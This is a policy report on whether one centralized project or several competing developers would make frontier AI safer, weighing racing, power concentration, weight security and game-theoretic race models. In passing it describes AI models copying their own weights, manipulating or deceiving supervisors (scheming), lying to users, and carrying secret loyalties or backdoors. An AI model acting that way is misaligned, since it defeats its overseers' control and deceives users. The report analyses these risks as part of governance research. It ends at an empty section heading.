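# Does centralized or distributed research produce safer frontier AI?

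## What is being compared, and how frontier AI research is organized now

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In late 2026 a handful of competing companies build most of these systems, and each decides for itself what to build, how fast, and when to release it. Some people want to replace this arrangement with one national or international project. Others expect such a project to make AI more dangerous. They disagree about whether *centralized research*, in which one body makes those decisions, produces safer frontier AI than *distributed research*, in which several organizations make them independently.

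The question has become practical. In September 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported on the leaked stock-market prospectus of Anthropic, a leading US developer. The company laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That year, a socialist senator and a Republican president both proposed that the US government take shares in such companies.

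Most of the worry concerns two dangers. *Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system does and what its builders meant it to do. Developers shape a modern system's behavior through training, adjusting billions of internal numbers (the *weights*) until the outputs score well, but good scores do not guarantee good behavior in situations the training never covered. Misalignment in a weak system may only produce a wrong answer, but in a very capable one it could lead to a loss of human control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a model that copies its own weights off the company's computers or manipulates the people who supervise it. Nobody knows how hard this is to prevent; Anthropic has put the difficulty anywhere from very easy to impossible. *Catastrophic misuse* occurs when a person sets out to do mass harm, for instance with a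 new biological weapon, and an AI system helps. This can happen even when the system has no fault.

### Five meanings of "centralized"

People use the word "centralized" for at least five different features of research, and each can change while the others stay put.

The simplest distinction is the number of projects. A *single project* is one organization, national or international, that does all frontier AI development in its territory. A single US project would not include the Chinese laboratories, so the world would still have at least two developers, and probably more.

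A single project can give the authority to stop a release to one director or divide it among several people or groups. Hastings-Woodhouse, who analyzes a US government project without endorsing one, would let technical staff as well as leaders trigger an emergency pause. Congress would also give a board of technical experts binding power over the training of new models. Five separate companies could all answer to one regulator with the power to block a release by any of them.

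Research groups can share their findings freely or hardly at all, and separate companies share less than an outsider might assume. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose their training code or the size of their models and datasets, according to Fudan University's summary of the 2026 AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 were released without training code and only four were fully open-source. A state project could restrict sharing further through *compartmentalization*, which gives each worker only the information needed for their own task. It also matters which findings are shared. *Capability findings* make AI systems more powerful, and *safety findings* make them less likely to do harm. It is hard to share safety findings while holding back capability findings, because one experiment often yields both.

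Ownership is another feature, and it doesn't always go with control. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government direct the supply of materials and compel companies to accept defense contracts. A president might use it to claim so much computing hardware for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model, even though shareholders would still own the AI companies. The act may not allow this without approval from Congress or the courts.

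The last feature is how authority is divided inside each organization. A private company might be one of five competitors, while its chief executive alone picks the research direction, training schedule and release date, and staff have nowhere to appeal. The industry is distributed, but a researcher at that company works under strict central command. A government project might do all of a country's frontier work and still contain rival teams. In a similar project sketched by Hastings-Woodhouse, each approach to alignment gets its own team because nobody knows which will succeed. The teams meet regularly to compare results and merge only if one direction looks especially promising. This is as centralized as research can be by number of projects or owners, but several groups inside it follow different ideas.

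It is less clear how much those groups can do for safety. An *independent check* is a test or review by people who do not share the builder's incentives, methods or bosses. Rival teams in one state project share a budget and a boss, though their methods may well differ. A team that expects its boss to want good news has a reason to withhold bad news.

Centralizing the research is also different from centralizing the rules. A *common rule* is a limit or standard that binds every developer while leaving them separate organizations. The United States briefly had a mild one. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to notify the government before training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and to disclose the results of their tests for dangerous abilities. It did not prescribe any particular test, and the Trump administration reversed it in January 2025.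 The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, leaves the companies to police themselves. Someone who wants all developers to slow down together could therefore ask for a common rule without asking for a single project. A good deal of confusion in this debate comes from treating the two as one demand.

### What "safer" means

Here, an arrangement is safer if it lowers the chance of catastrophe, meaning mass death or a lasting loss of people's ability to govern themselves. This definition excludes many real harms of AI, such as lost jobs and invaded privacy, but includes *power concentration*, which occurs when so few people control advanced AI that others can no longer restrain them. Hastings-Woodhouse lists "internal power grabs" among the emergencies a state project would need to plan for, along with theft of the weights and military threats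 from abroad.

Legislators may set the threshold much lower. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) attacks a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in October 2026, which would set the threshold for blocking a model's release at harm to more than 50 people or damage above $1 billion. An accident of that size would be terrible, but a society can recover and learn from it, which it can't count on doing after losing control of a system more capable than its makers.

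The relevant risk is the total risk to the world, not the risk from any one developer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five companies has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. A single project with a 5% chance would be riskier than any one of the five companies, but the world would be safer with it than with all five. This result depends heavily on independence. Developers who hire from the same pool and train on similar data may make *correlated errors*, mistakes that several teams or systems make together. If the five companies could only fail together, the combined chance would drop to 2%. But their agreement that a system is safe would then be weak evidence, because the other four would miss any flaw that one missed.

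Of course, the individual chances are not fixed. The structure of research can change them, and it can do so by two routes.

One is coordination on caution. Careful testing takes time, and a company that delays loses customers and investors. *Racing* means giving up caution for speed because a rival might arrive first. A single project has no domestic rival and can decide on its own to slow down, whereas several companies need an agreement or a common rule, and a way to tell whether the others are following it. A single project might not want to slow down, though. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that a US government project would mainly aim to beat foreign adversaries, so urges its leaders to keep open the option of giving up the race.

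The other route is *error correction*, which means finding and fixing mistakes before they do serious harm. Several organizations appear to have an advantage over a single project here, since each has its own methods and some motive to expose a rival's flaws. A single project would have to deliberately set up internal critics and protect them from its own management. The advantage shrinks if the companies hide their work from one another or tend to make the same mistakes. A structure may do well on one route and badly on the other, so knowing which structure can slow down most easily isn't enough to tell which is safer.

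### Who builds frontier AI in late 2026

Five US developers stand out for the computing power they use: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which many people still call xAI. They make up the initial list in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Basu reports that in late September 2026 OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion.

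Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), and that Anthropic probably had the equivalent of more than a million. Neither company owns much of this hardware. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Google and Amazon, so Google supplies a competitor. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory belong to parent companies that own vast numbers of chips, though Epoch AI notes that the parents use much of that capacity for other things. Epoch AI also estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. US frontier research is distributed among at least five developers, but it runs on hardware with few owners, and a government that wanted to enforce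 a common rule could start with those owners.

The Chinese laboratories closest to the frontier include DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, according to the State of AI Report. How close they are depends on the measure. The United Nations University, citing the AI Index, reports that in March 2026 Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek were all within 25 points of one another on Arena, a leaderboard on which users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A 25-point lead on such a scale means winning only about 54% of the comparisons. But votes reflect what users like in ordinary use, and may miss differences that show only on the hardest tasks. Chinese companies are clearly behind in hardware. Epoch AI estimates that together they owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest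 US cloud companies.

Many of the Chinese models are *open-weight*, meaning that the developer publishes the weights and anyone with enough hardware can run or modify the model. Once the weights are published, nobody can recall them. China took the global lead in open-weight development during 2025, according to a Stanford analysis reported by the technology news site The Decoder. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, a gap about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Open-weight models therefore limit what any national project could achieve alone. If that lag held and a US project paused for a year, open-weight models would match its own well before the year ended, unless the pause also slowed the open-weight developers or their governments joined it.

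### The US debate over stakes and nationalization

In February 2026, the US government showed how much pressure it can put on an AI developer it does not own. During a contract dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, interpreted the statement as an attempt to destroy the company. From the spring on, the debate shifted to ownership.

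In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders argued that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share the wealth and the decision-making. On June 18, his Senate office announced the resulting bill in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies. The president would nominate a seven-member commission from a bipartisan list, subject to Senate confirmation. The commission would vote the shares and could use them to block company decisions. Fortune (2026) thought the bill was unlikely to become law.

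*MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that President Trump said on June 5 that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, calling the idea a "partnership in this revolution". A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested giving US sovereign funds a 5% stake in each leading company. In an interview that TIME (2026) published on October 1, Trump ruled out nationalization but would not rule out stakes. He also warned that regulation could put the companies out of business and said they had to be responsible for themselves, so he was turning away from strict common regulation as well as from a state project. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) adds that Anthropic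 and the administration both denied having discussed a stake. At the end of October, Ackerman called for nationalization, arguing that a handful of owners could not be trusted with a weapon of mass destruction.

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer rejects the whole range of proposals. He distinguishes "hard" nationalization, or outright government ownership, from "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing, and argues that both replace the trial and error of competing firms with political decisions. The differences between the proposals matter more for safety than he allows. A 5% holding would bring the government money but almost no power to stop a release. Sanders's bill would create that power but leave the companies separate. Even full nationalization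 need not produce a single project, because a government could own five laboratories and let them compete. As written, none of the main 2026 US proposals for public stakes would merge the developers into one.

### The kinds of evidence

Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence because no one has built frontier AI through both centralized and distributed research. They also can't compare the number of AI catastrophes under each arrangement, because none on the scale at issue has happened.

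Mathematical models of competing developers show what follows from stated assumptions about speed, risk and reward, and can be no better than those assumptions. Experiments with groups of people, and recently of AI models, let researchers change a group's structure while holding everything else constant, but the stakes are small and the tasks short. Statistical studies of science cover thousands of papers and laboratories, but they measure outcomes such as citations and failed replications, which are quite different from disasters. Comparisons between countries' research systems cover whole institutions over decades, but countries differ in too many other ways for anyone to attribute the results to structure alone. Historical projects in other dangerous technologies had the most similar stakes, though there are few of them, and their engineers usually understood the physics of what they were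 building better than AI developers understand their models. The record of today's AI companies covers the technology and people in question, but nearly all of it comes from competing companies, and there is no single project to compare them with.

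## The arguments for one project and for several

The fullest treatment of the question is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar published in December 2024 and updated the following March. Forethought is a research group that studies how the world could handle very advanced AI. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is, roughly, AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Davidson and Hadshar call their post a rough research note, and some of the best arguments on both sides are in the many replies to it.

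Davidson and Hadshar ask what would change if all the Western projects merged, or if all but the leading one shut down. Either change would require heavy US government involvement. By "Western" they mostly mean American, and they count Google DeepMind as American because most of its data centers are in the United States. They count projects by the number of organizations doing *pre-training*, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, so five companies that needed a regulator's approval for each training run would still be five projects. They consider how centralizing would affect racing, power concentration and information security.

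### Racing at home and with China

The simplest argument for a single project is that it would have no domestic rival to race. Davidson and Hadshar accept this but expect the gain to be modest, because teams inside one project can also race each other and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition may even encourage caution, an effect often called a *race to the top*. Companies can look for flaws in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and sell safer products if customers want them and can tell which products are safer.

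Aaron Scher, who wrote the most substantial reply, saw no such race in 2024. He said companies published safety research, but mostly research with no direct use in products. He argued that a method that really made models safer would be valuable intellectual property, and companies would have to hand it to their competitors. Davidson answered that customers benefit from AI they can trust, so a company that could prove its system was aligned would have a selling point.

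The two discussed the question again in 2025. By then, several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and Scher observed that many people, including him, had switched to them anyway because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this weakened the case for relying on customer pressure, but doubted that a typical government project would do much better. Scher added that a model that hides its misalignment will behave well in everyday use, so customers may never see the fault they are supposed to punish.

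A single project might also have a longer lead over China, because it would pool computing power that rivals now split. Davidson and Hadshar treat the size of the lead as the main influence on how hard the US races. With a lead of two years rather than two months, a country could spend a year on testing and still be ahead. Speeding up early could therefore allow more caution later. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill accepts that AGI would arrive sooner under his plan. He would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, so that the project could stop and start when it chose. He thinks it would be worth a great deal to be able to stop now and then, even if each pause lasted only a few months.

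This plan could fail if China responds. Davidson and Hadshar expect the Chinese government to see a US merger as a sign that AGI matters above all else and that the US wants to dominate, and therefore to centralize and accelerate its own AI development. It might also try to hold the US back, for example by blockading Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. If both countries sped up equally, the lead would stay the same and everyone would have less time for safety work. Davidson and Hadshar say one way they could be wrong is that China may not have enough hardware to keep up, and China's small share of the world's AI computing power gives this some support. One commenter pointed out that a project founded to make AI safe would send China a different signal from one founded to beat China, but they thought the second kind much more likely.

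Centralization might not speed up the US at all. John Wentworth, another commenter, thought it would probably slow progress massively, and that the authors had missed the most important consideration. He argued that many nuclear fusion projects were learning quickly in the 1960s, until the advocates of one very large tokamak (a doughnut-shaped magnetic reactor) won most of the government funding and kept it for about half a century, and research on most other designs stopped. Someone else replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets and electronics, so centralization may have been a result of fusion's difficulty rather than its cause.

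If Wentworth is right about fusion, the lesson for AI safety is mixed. Slower progress would give alignment researchers more time, but a project that stops funding alternatives can get stuck on a bad method, including a bad safety method. The authors answered that bureaucracy slows everything, and that they would rather have a competent organization that prioritizes work on AI risk.

Even a project with a long lead might not use it to proceed cautiously. If politicians have justified the project as a way to beat China, slowing down at the critical moment could look like surrender. One such proposal, quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse, is the 2024 recommendation by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a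 government that races should avoid rules and voluntary limits that slow its own developers, and try to slow everyone else's. A pause would break the first of those commitments.

On the other side, several commenters argued that one project is easier to stop because fewer people need convincing. Researchers who noticed early signs of *scheming*, in which a model deceives its supervisors to pursue its own aims, could study them before going further, with no domestic rival to overtake them. Both sides could be right, since a merger may reduce the number of people who have to agree to a pause while making a pause more politically damaging for each of them.

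### Each project as a risky draw

Scher thought the post had left out an argument that holds even if nobody races. He imagined an urn of possible AI systems, some aligned and some misaligned. Each AGI project draws from the urn, so more projects mean a higher chance that somebody draws a misaligned one. At his example figure of a 5% risk per draw, five independent draws carry a combined risk of about 23%.

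More draws also produce more aligned systems, so the argument needs the further premise that a bad draw does more harm than a good one can prevent. Scher accepts this premise because he thinks attack is easier than defense. Humans die easily, threats against a small number of people might be enough to seize power, and engineered pandemics already seem to favor the attacker. An aligned system that arrived three months before a misaligned one would then offer little protection. He would prefer a tightly controlled process in which people inspect each system carefully, use the aligned ones for alignment research, and don't draw again until they are confident of the result.

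*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) puts a similar worry more strongly, comparing development by several competing powers to "global Russian roulette". It adds that even developers who try to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Scher's argument doesn't depend on such disagreement, because five equally careful developers with identical beliefs would still make five draws.

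Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and that going from one project to two or three is not obviously harmful. She was more worried about a misaligned system with no equals than about one in a world that also contained powerful aligned systems. Davidson went further and argued that a single responsible company might make the whole field safer. It could find an alignment method that works on very capable models and share it, produce convincing experimental evidence that standard training leads to power-seeking AI, or show that safe development can be profitable, which would leave its competitors without an excuse. Scher guessed that, if these things happened, the first would have a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, the second 30% and the third 20%. But he doubted that companies would give away their secrets, and he asked what alarming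 evidence would lead to if nobody had the power to stop the other developers.

Davidson offered a comparison that shows where the two sides disagree. In one case there are five projects, two of which have solved alignment. In the other there is a single project with a 40% chance of solving it. The expected share of aligned systems is 40% either way. With one project, there is a 60% chance that the only advanced AI is misaligned. With five, there are certain to be both aligned and misaligned systems. Davidson prefers the five. Whether he is right depends on whether two aligned systems can contain three misaligned ones, or whether any of the three could cause a catastrophe alone. He expects the answer to change over time. For current systems and those of the next few years, he thinks the benefit of having some aligned systems far outweighs the danger from misaligned ones, but this could easily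 reverse once AI is superhuman and able to design world-ending weapons.

The risky-draws argument supports having one body approve every dangerous training run, and a single project is only one way to arrange that. A single project that trains a new model every few months also draws repeatedly, while five companies that need one body's permission can draw only when it agrees. Scher said that regulation this strict amounts to centralization, whereas Davidson reserved the word for a single project. This report calls such a permit system a common rule.

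### Power concentration

The main objection to a single project is that it would hold too much power. Davidson and Hadshar argue that a merged project would have more resources than any one company has now, and no competitor with similar abilities. They add that it would be closer to the government, because the president's attention is limited and the White House can form closer ties with each project when there are fewer. At the extreme, a small group that controlled both the government and the only advanced AI might seize power permanently.

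A merger would also remove the outsiders best able to catch wrongdoing. The authors give the example of a *secret loyalty*, an undetected bias in an AI system toward the interests of its developers or some other small group. The system might give everyone advice that subtly favors that group, or contain a hidden backdoor. Competing companies employ people with the skill to find a secret loyalty and a motive to publicize it. After a merger, most of those people would work for the organization they would need to expose. The authors admit that competition can also let a secret loyalty go undetected, because a fierce race gives a chief executive an excuse to skip the internal checks that would catch it.

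Competition also affects access, because it pushes companies to sell their best models early and cheaply, while a monopolist could charge high prices for weaker models and keep the strongest for itself. One commenter dismissed this because people could wait a few more years for the benefits. The reply was that the concern is the imbalance of power during those years, which could have lasting effects.

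A government could write safeguards into a single project, such as limits on its legal authority or a duty to let many companies adapt and sell its models. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that these would last. A company in a competitive market has to keep selling to survive, but a monopoly's safeguards depend on policy, and whoever controls the policy can drop them. They say they have seen no convincing plan to stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. *All Watched Over* (2026) makes the related argument that the United States has lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances, not because all its presidents were virtuous or brilliant. It concludes that developers should distribute power from the start, because they may be unable to reach a decentralized future by centralized means.

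Leaving AI with private companies can also concentrate power, which is why Ackerman wants to nationalize them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an extreme case in which AI improves so fast that the first project to reach AGI becomes a world government in practice. A private company would be a poor candidate because its systems might answer to its chief executive or, at best, its largest shareholders, and corporate boards were not designed to govern political power. A government-led project backed by several democratic countries looks safer there. The note argues that this possibility makes such a project more attractive, not that it is the best option overall.

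A distributed industry protects against power concentration only while its members remain roughly equal in power. Davidson defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as control of more than 99% of economic output that its holder can keep indefinitely. If one of five companies gained that, the other four could not restrain it. Davidson and Hadshar think that outside oversight and rules forcing the leader to sell competitors access to slightly older models could make such an advantage very unlikely, so their preferred structure would also need government involvement.

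Concentrated authority also makes one leader's mistakes matter more. Xavier O'Rourke, replying on another forum, listed the many small decisions that determine how well an AI project runs, from hiring to debugging, and argued that a single project would probably be managed less well than the best of several competitors. He also thought the Manhattan Project was a poor guide, because private companies already have strong incentives to build AGI and nobody yet knows how the first one will work. Gibbons (2026) likewise argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Comparing a single project with the best competitor, as O'Rourke does, makes sense for speed, since the best-run company can take the lead whatever the others do. But the worst-run company may matter more for safety, so a fair test would compare a single project with all the companies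 it would replace.

Another commenter had been drafting a similar post but stopped weighing the benefits of a national project after concluding that the incoming Trump administration would put someone careless in charge. Even if that prediction is wrong, the case for a single project depends heavily on who would run it. If several companies are developing AI, a bad appointment at one leaves the others free to act differently, although they would still be exposed to any damage it caused.

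### Protecting the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, a larger budget, and probably access to the government's best protection. Scher illustrated the advantage with invented numbers. In the example, a thief has a 50% chance of breaking into one central project. With three projects, the thief might have to divide the effort and have only a 33% chance against each, but the chance of breaking into at least one would be 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. Three projects would be as safe as one only if the thief's chance against each were no more than about 21%.

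His calculation assumes that the three defenses fail independently and that any one theft is as harmful as stealing the central project's model. Scher acknowledged that companies' models may differ in capability, but pointed out that the argument from balanced power works only if they are similar. In that case, thieves would have several similarly valuable targets.

Davidson and Hadshar agree that a single project would be harder to steal from, all else equal, but they expect thieves to try harder and sooner. The project might also be bigger than the companies it replaced combined. Hadshar imagines three companies with 100 employees each becoming a national effort with 1,000, any of whom could leak secrets or turn out to be a spy. One commenter objected that the motive for theft should depend on how capable the model is, not on who built it. Davidson and Hadshar replied that China would learn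 from the merger itself how much the US valued AGI.

They also disputed a commenter's claim that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. Hadshar replied that the important question is whether each project is secure enough for the risk involved. She expected that the US government could protect two to five projects well enough to resist most attacks by foreign states, though the companies would still have to accept that protection. The benefit of merging also depends on who is trying to steal the models. Better defenses would stop many criminals and smaller states, but perhaps not China, which has the most skill and the strongest motive. The authors therefore expect centralization to do more against the general spread of dangerous models than against Chinese theft.

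### The verdict and later changes of mind

Forethought's best guess in 2024 was that centralization is "probably net bad", mainly because of power concentration. Davidson and Hadshar held this view loosely, writing that it was very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad, and that nobody should be very confident it would be good. Centralizing might turn out better if regulation fails to control racing between companies, or if only a single project can be made secure. They also put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%, lower than many of their readers did, and said they had not modeled how to weigh it against the danger of dictatorship. One commenter thought the whole conclusion depended on that low estimate, since it matters much less which humans are in charge of AI if humans lose control of it altogether.

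The authors were more confident that how well either structure is implemented matters more than which one is chosen. But good versions of both tend to be possible under the same government, because one competent enough to run a safe single project could probably also regulate several companies well, and an incompetent one might fail at both.

By 2025, Davidson had become more worried about race dynamics. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but probably also better than six. On that view, the US industry of late 2026, with at least five major developers, might be safer with fewer, though merging them all into one would go too far.

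In January 2026, MacAskill tentatively took the opposite view, calling an international project the most desirable feasible way to govern the transition to AI that far exceeds human abilities. He thought that a monopoly on AGI development could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misalignment. A coalition of democratic countries would oversee his project, unlike the one that Davidson and Hadshar assessed. The US would still hold 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone, but major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. He hopes that this would keep any one country from controlling superintelligence. When comparing his project with well-regulated companies, he shared Davidson and Hadshar's worry about concentrated power and also worried about bureaucracy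 and poor decision-making. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which includes his note, describes most of its contents as work in progress that the group doesn't currently plan to pursue further.

### Claims that evidence can test

The two sides disagree partly about values, such as how to compare a dictatorship with a loss of control to AI. Much of the dispute, however, rests on factual claims about how organizations and governments behave:

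1. Developers take less care when they have close rivals, and the problem gets worse as rivals multiply.
2. An organization with a comfortable lead spends some of it on caution.
3. When one country centralizes research on a powerful technology, its main rival speeds up.
4. A project that a government founded to win a race can still stop when its own staff find a serious danger.
5. Competitors expose one another's safety failures, and customers or regulators then reward the safer company.
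6. Safety methods and evidence from one careful developer spread to the others quickly enough to matter.
7. Developers' failures are independent enough that each additional project adds substantially to the total risk.
8. Outside experts catch misconduct and technical errors that people inside a single organization miss or conceal.
9. A single leadership sticks with a mistaken approach for longer when no independent group is trying another.
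10. One large, heavily protected project loses fewer secrets than several smaller ones with government help.
11. Legal limits on a powerful central project survive once its leaders want to remove them.

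## Mathematical models of competing developers

Much of this dispute is about how developers respond to one another. Economists typically model such interactions by specifying what each developer wants and can do, then looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no developer can do better by changing only its own. Such a model can show whether competition would make developers less careful, and how much that depends on the number of rivals, the size of the lead and what each developer knows about the others.

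### A lead buys safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model that much of the later work extends. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a *capability*, c, which measures how fast it could work without precautions, and chooses a *safety level*, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

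Teams can also care who wins. Each values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* toward the rival. A team with enmity 0 is equally happy whoever succeeds, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it holds back, the leader wins and the runner-up can expect (1 − e)s. Holding back is at least as good when

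s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake, so its safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At enmity 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster.

Extra teams make this race more dangerous because they tend to shrink the lead. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). At enmity 1, the expected risk is therefore 1 − 1/3, or about 67%, with two teams and 1 − 1/6, or about 83%, with five. These percentages depend on the assumed range of capabilities, so they are not forecasts. The two-team risk falls to 42% if the range runs from 0 to 2, which makes skill matter more relative to corner-cutting, or if enmity is halved instead.

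A lone team would have no rivals to stay ahead of, so it would choose a safety level of 1. It would then run no risk, because in the model any team can achieve complete safety by going slowly enough. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest encouraging teams to merge, which follows almost inevitably from their model.

Companies could also reduce enmity while staying separate. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every company to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Losers then get something they value from the winner's success, so companies have less reason to cut corners. Suppose companies pledge half the prize and regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls from 1 to 0.625, and the two-team risk falls from 67% to about 49%. This depends on the winner keeping its promise when it might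 be powerful enough to break it.

By the same algebra, a tax that took half of every company's profits would leave the race as dangerous as before if the money were spent on things the companies did not value, because it would shrink the winner's and losers' payoffs in the same proportion. The public stakes proposed in the US in 2026 would slow such a race only if the companies cared how the government spent its share of the profits, or if the government used its votes to slow them.

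### A prize for one, a danger for all

In Armstrong's model, each team makes a single choice and the winner takes everything. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that choose a pace of development over months or years. The *takeoff period* begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on capability research during this period. A catastrophe at any company wipes out the value of every company. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

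The central quantity is how much one more month of delay changes the total danger. Delay gives safety knowledge time to build up, but it also means living longer with dangerous systems. In Gan's main scenario, the first effect is larger. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add danger, and companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

Under a common rule, the companies accept another month of delay if it cuts the danger by at least r, the monthly discount rate, because all they lose is a month's interest. A racing company has a higher threshold. With N companies, it is

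Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. The N in the first term appears because each company counts only its own share of a danger that falls on all of them. The second term is the contest: a company that arrives earlier takes some of its rivals' chance at the prize. With three companies the threshold is 8.3% a month, of which the contest contributes 7.5 points. Under the common rule it is 0.25%.

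| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing companies | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing companies | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies, no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

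The row for the three-company race is an input to the model. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fits κ so that three racing companies spend half their compute on capability research. Gan also assumes that 5% of compute goes to safety, that compute doubles every six months, and that the prize is half of what the companies stand to gain. The remaining rows are the model's results, and they depend on all of these guesses.

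The common rule is extremely slow partly because Gan assumes that companies give no weight to what customers would gain from better AI. A government that counted those gains might choose something closer to the last row, where a year's delay still leaves nearly an even chance of catastrophe. The rule's benefit also depends on how dangerous the race is without it. If the race carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69.

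It is harder to say how much of the danger comes from the contest, because the estimate depends on which of two causes is removed first. Removing the reward for speed first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If companies first have to count all the danger they create, removing the reward closes only 39%. The two causes multiply each other, so Gan averages the two orders and gets 65%, or 44% in the scenario that starts from a 25% risk. Below a starting risk of about 12%, companies would exceed the assumed pace even without a contest, because they would have too little to fear from speed.

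One company can do little by slowing down alone. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three companies. Safety requirements without a speed limit also achieve much less than a common rule. If every company had to put 25% of its compute into safety, racing companies would raise their research share to 75%, and the risk would still be 53.6%. With the same safety share, a common rule would lower it to 4.1%. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord, which relies on audits, would not slow the race.

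The rows for two to five companies divide a fixed amount of danger among the companies, so they show how extra rivals change behavior but omit Scher's point that each project adds another chance of disaster. Gan also models the case where each company brings its own danger. Companies may then slow down a little as their number grows beyond three, but the total risk still rises with every company added, from one to five. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found a similar problem in an extension of Armstrong's model. When the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, each side benefits less from its own caution, and the race becomes more dangerous.

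Gan's threshold formula can also be used to compare a single project with a common rule. With N = 1, the formula reduces to r, the same threshold as under the common rule. If the total danger is held fixed, a lone developer and several companies bound by the rule would therefore choose the same pace. The model supports replacing unrestrained competition, but it does not show which of the two alternatives is better.

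### Dividing the same resources

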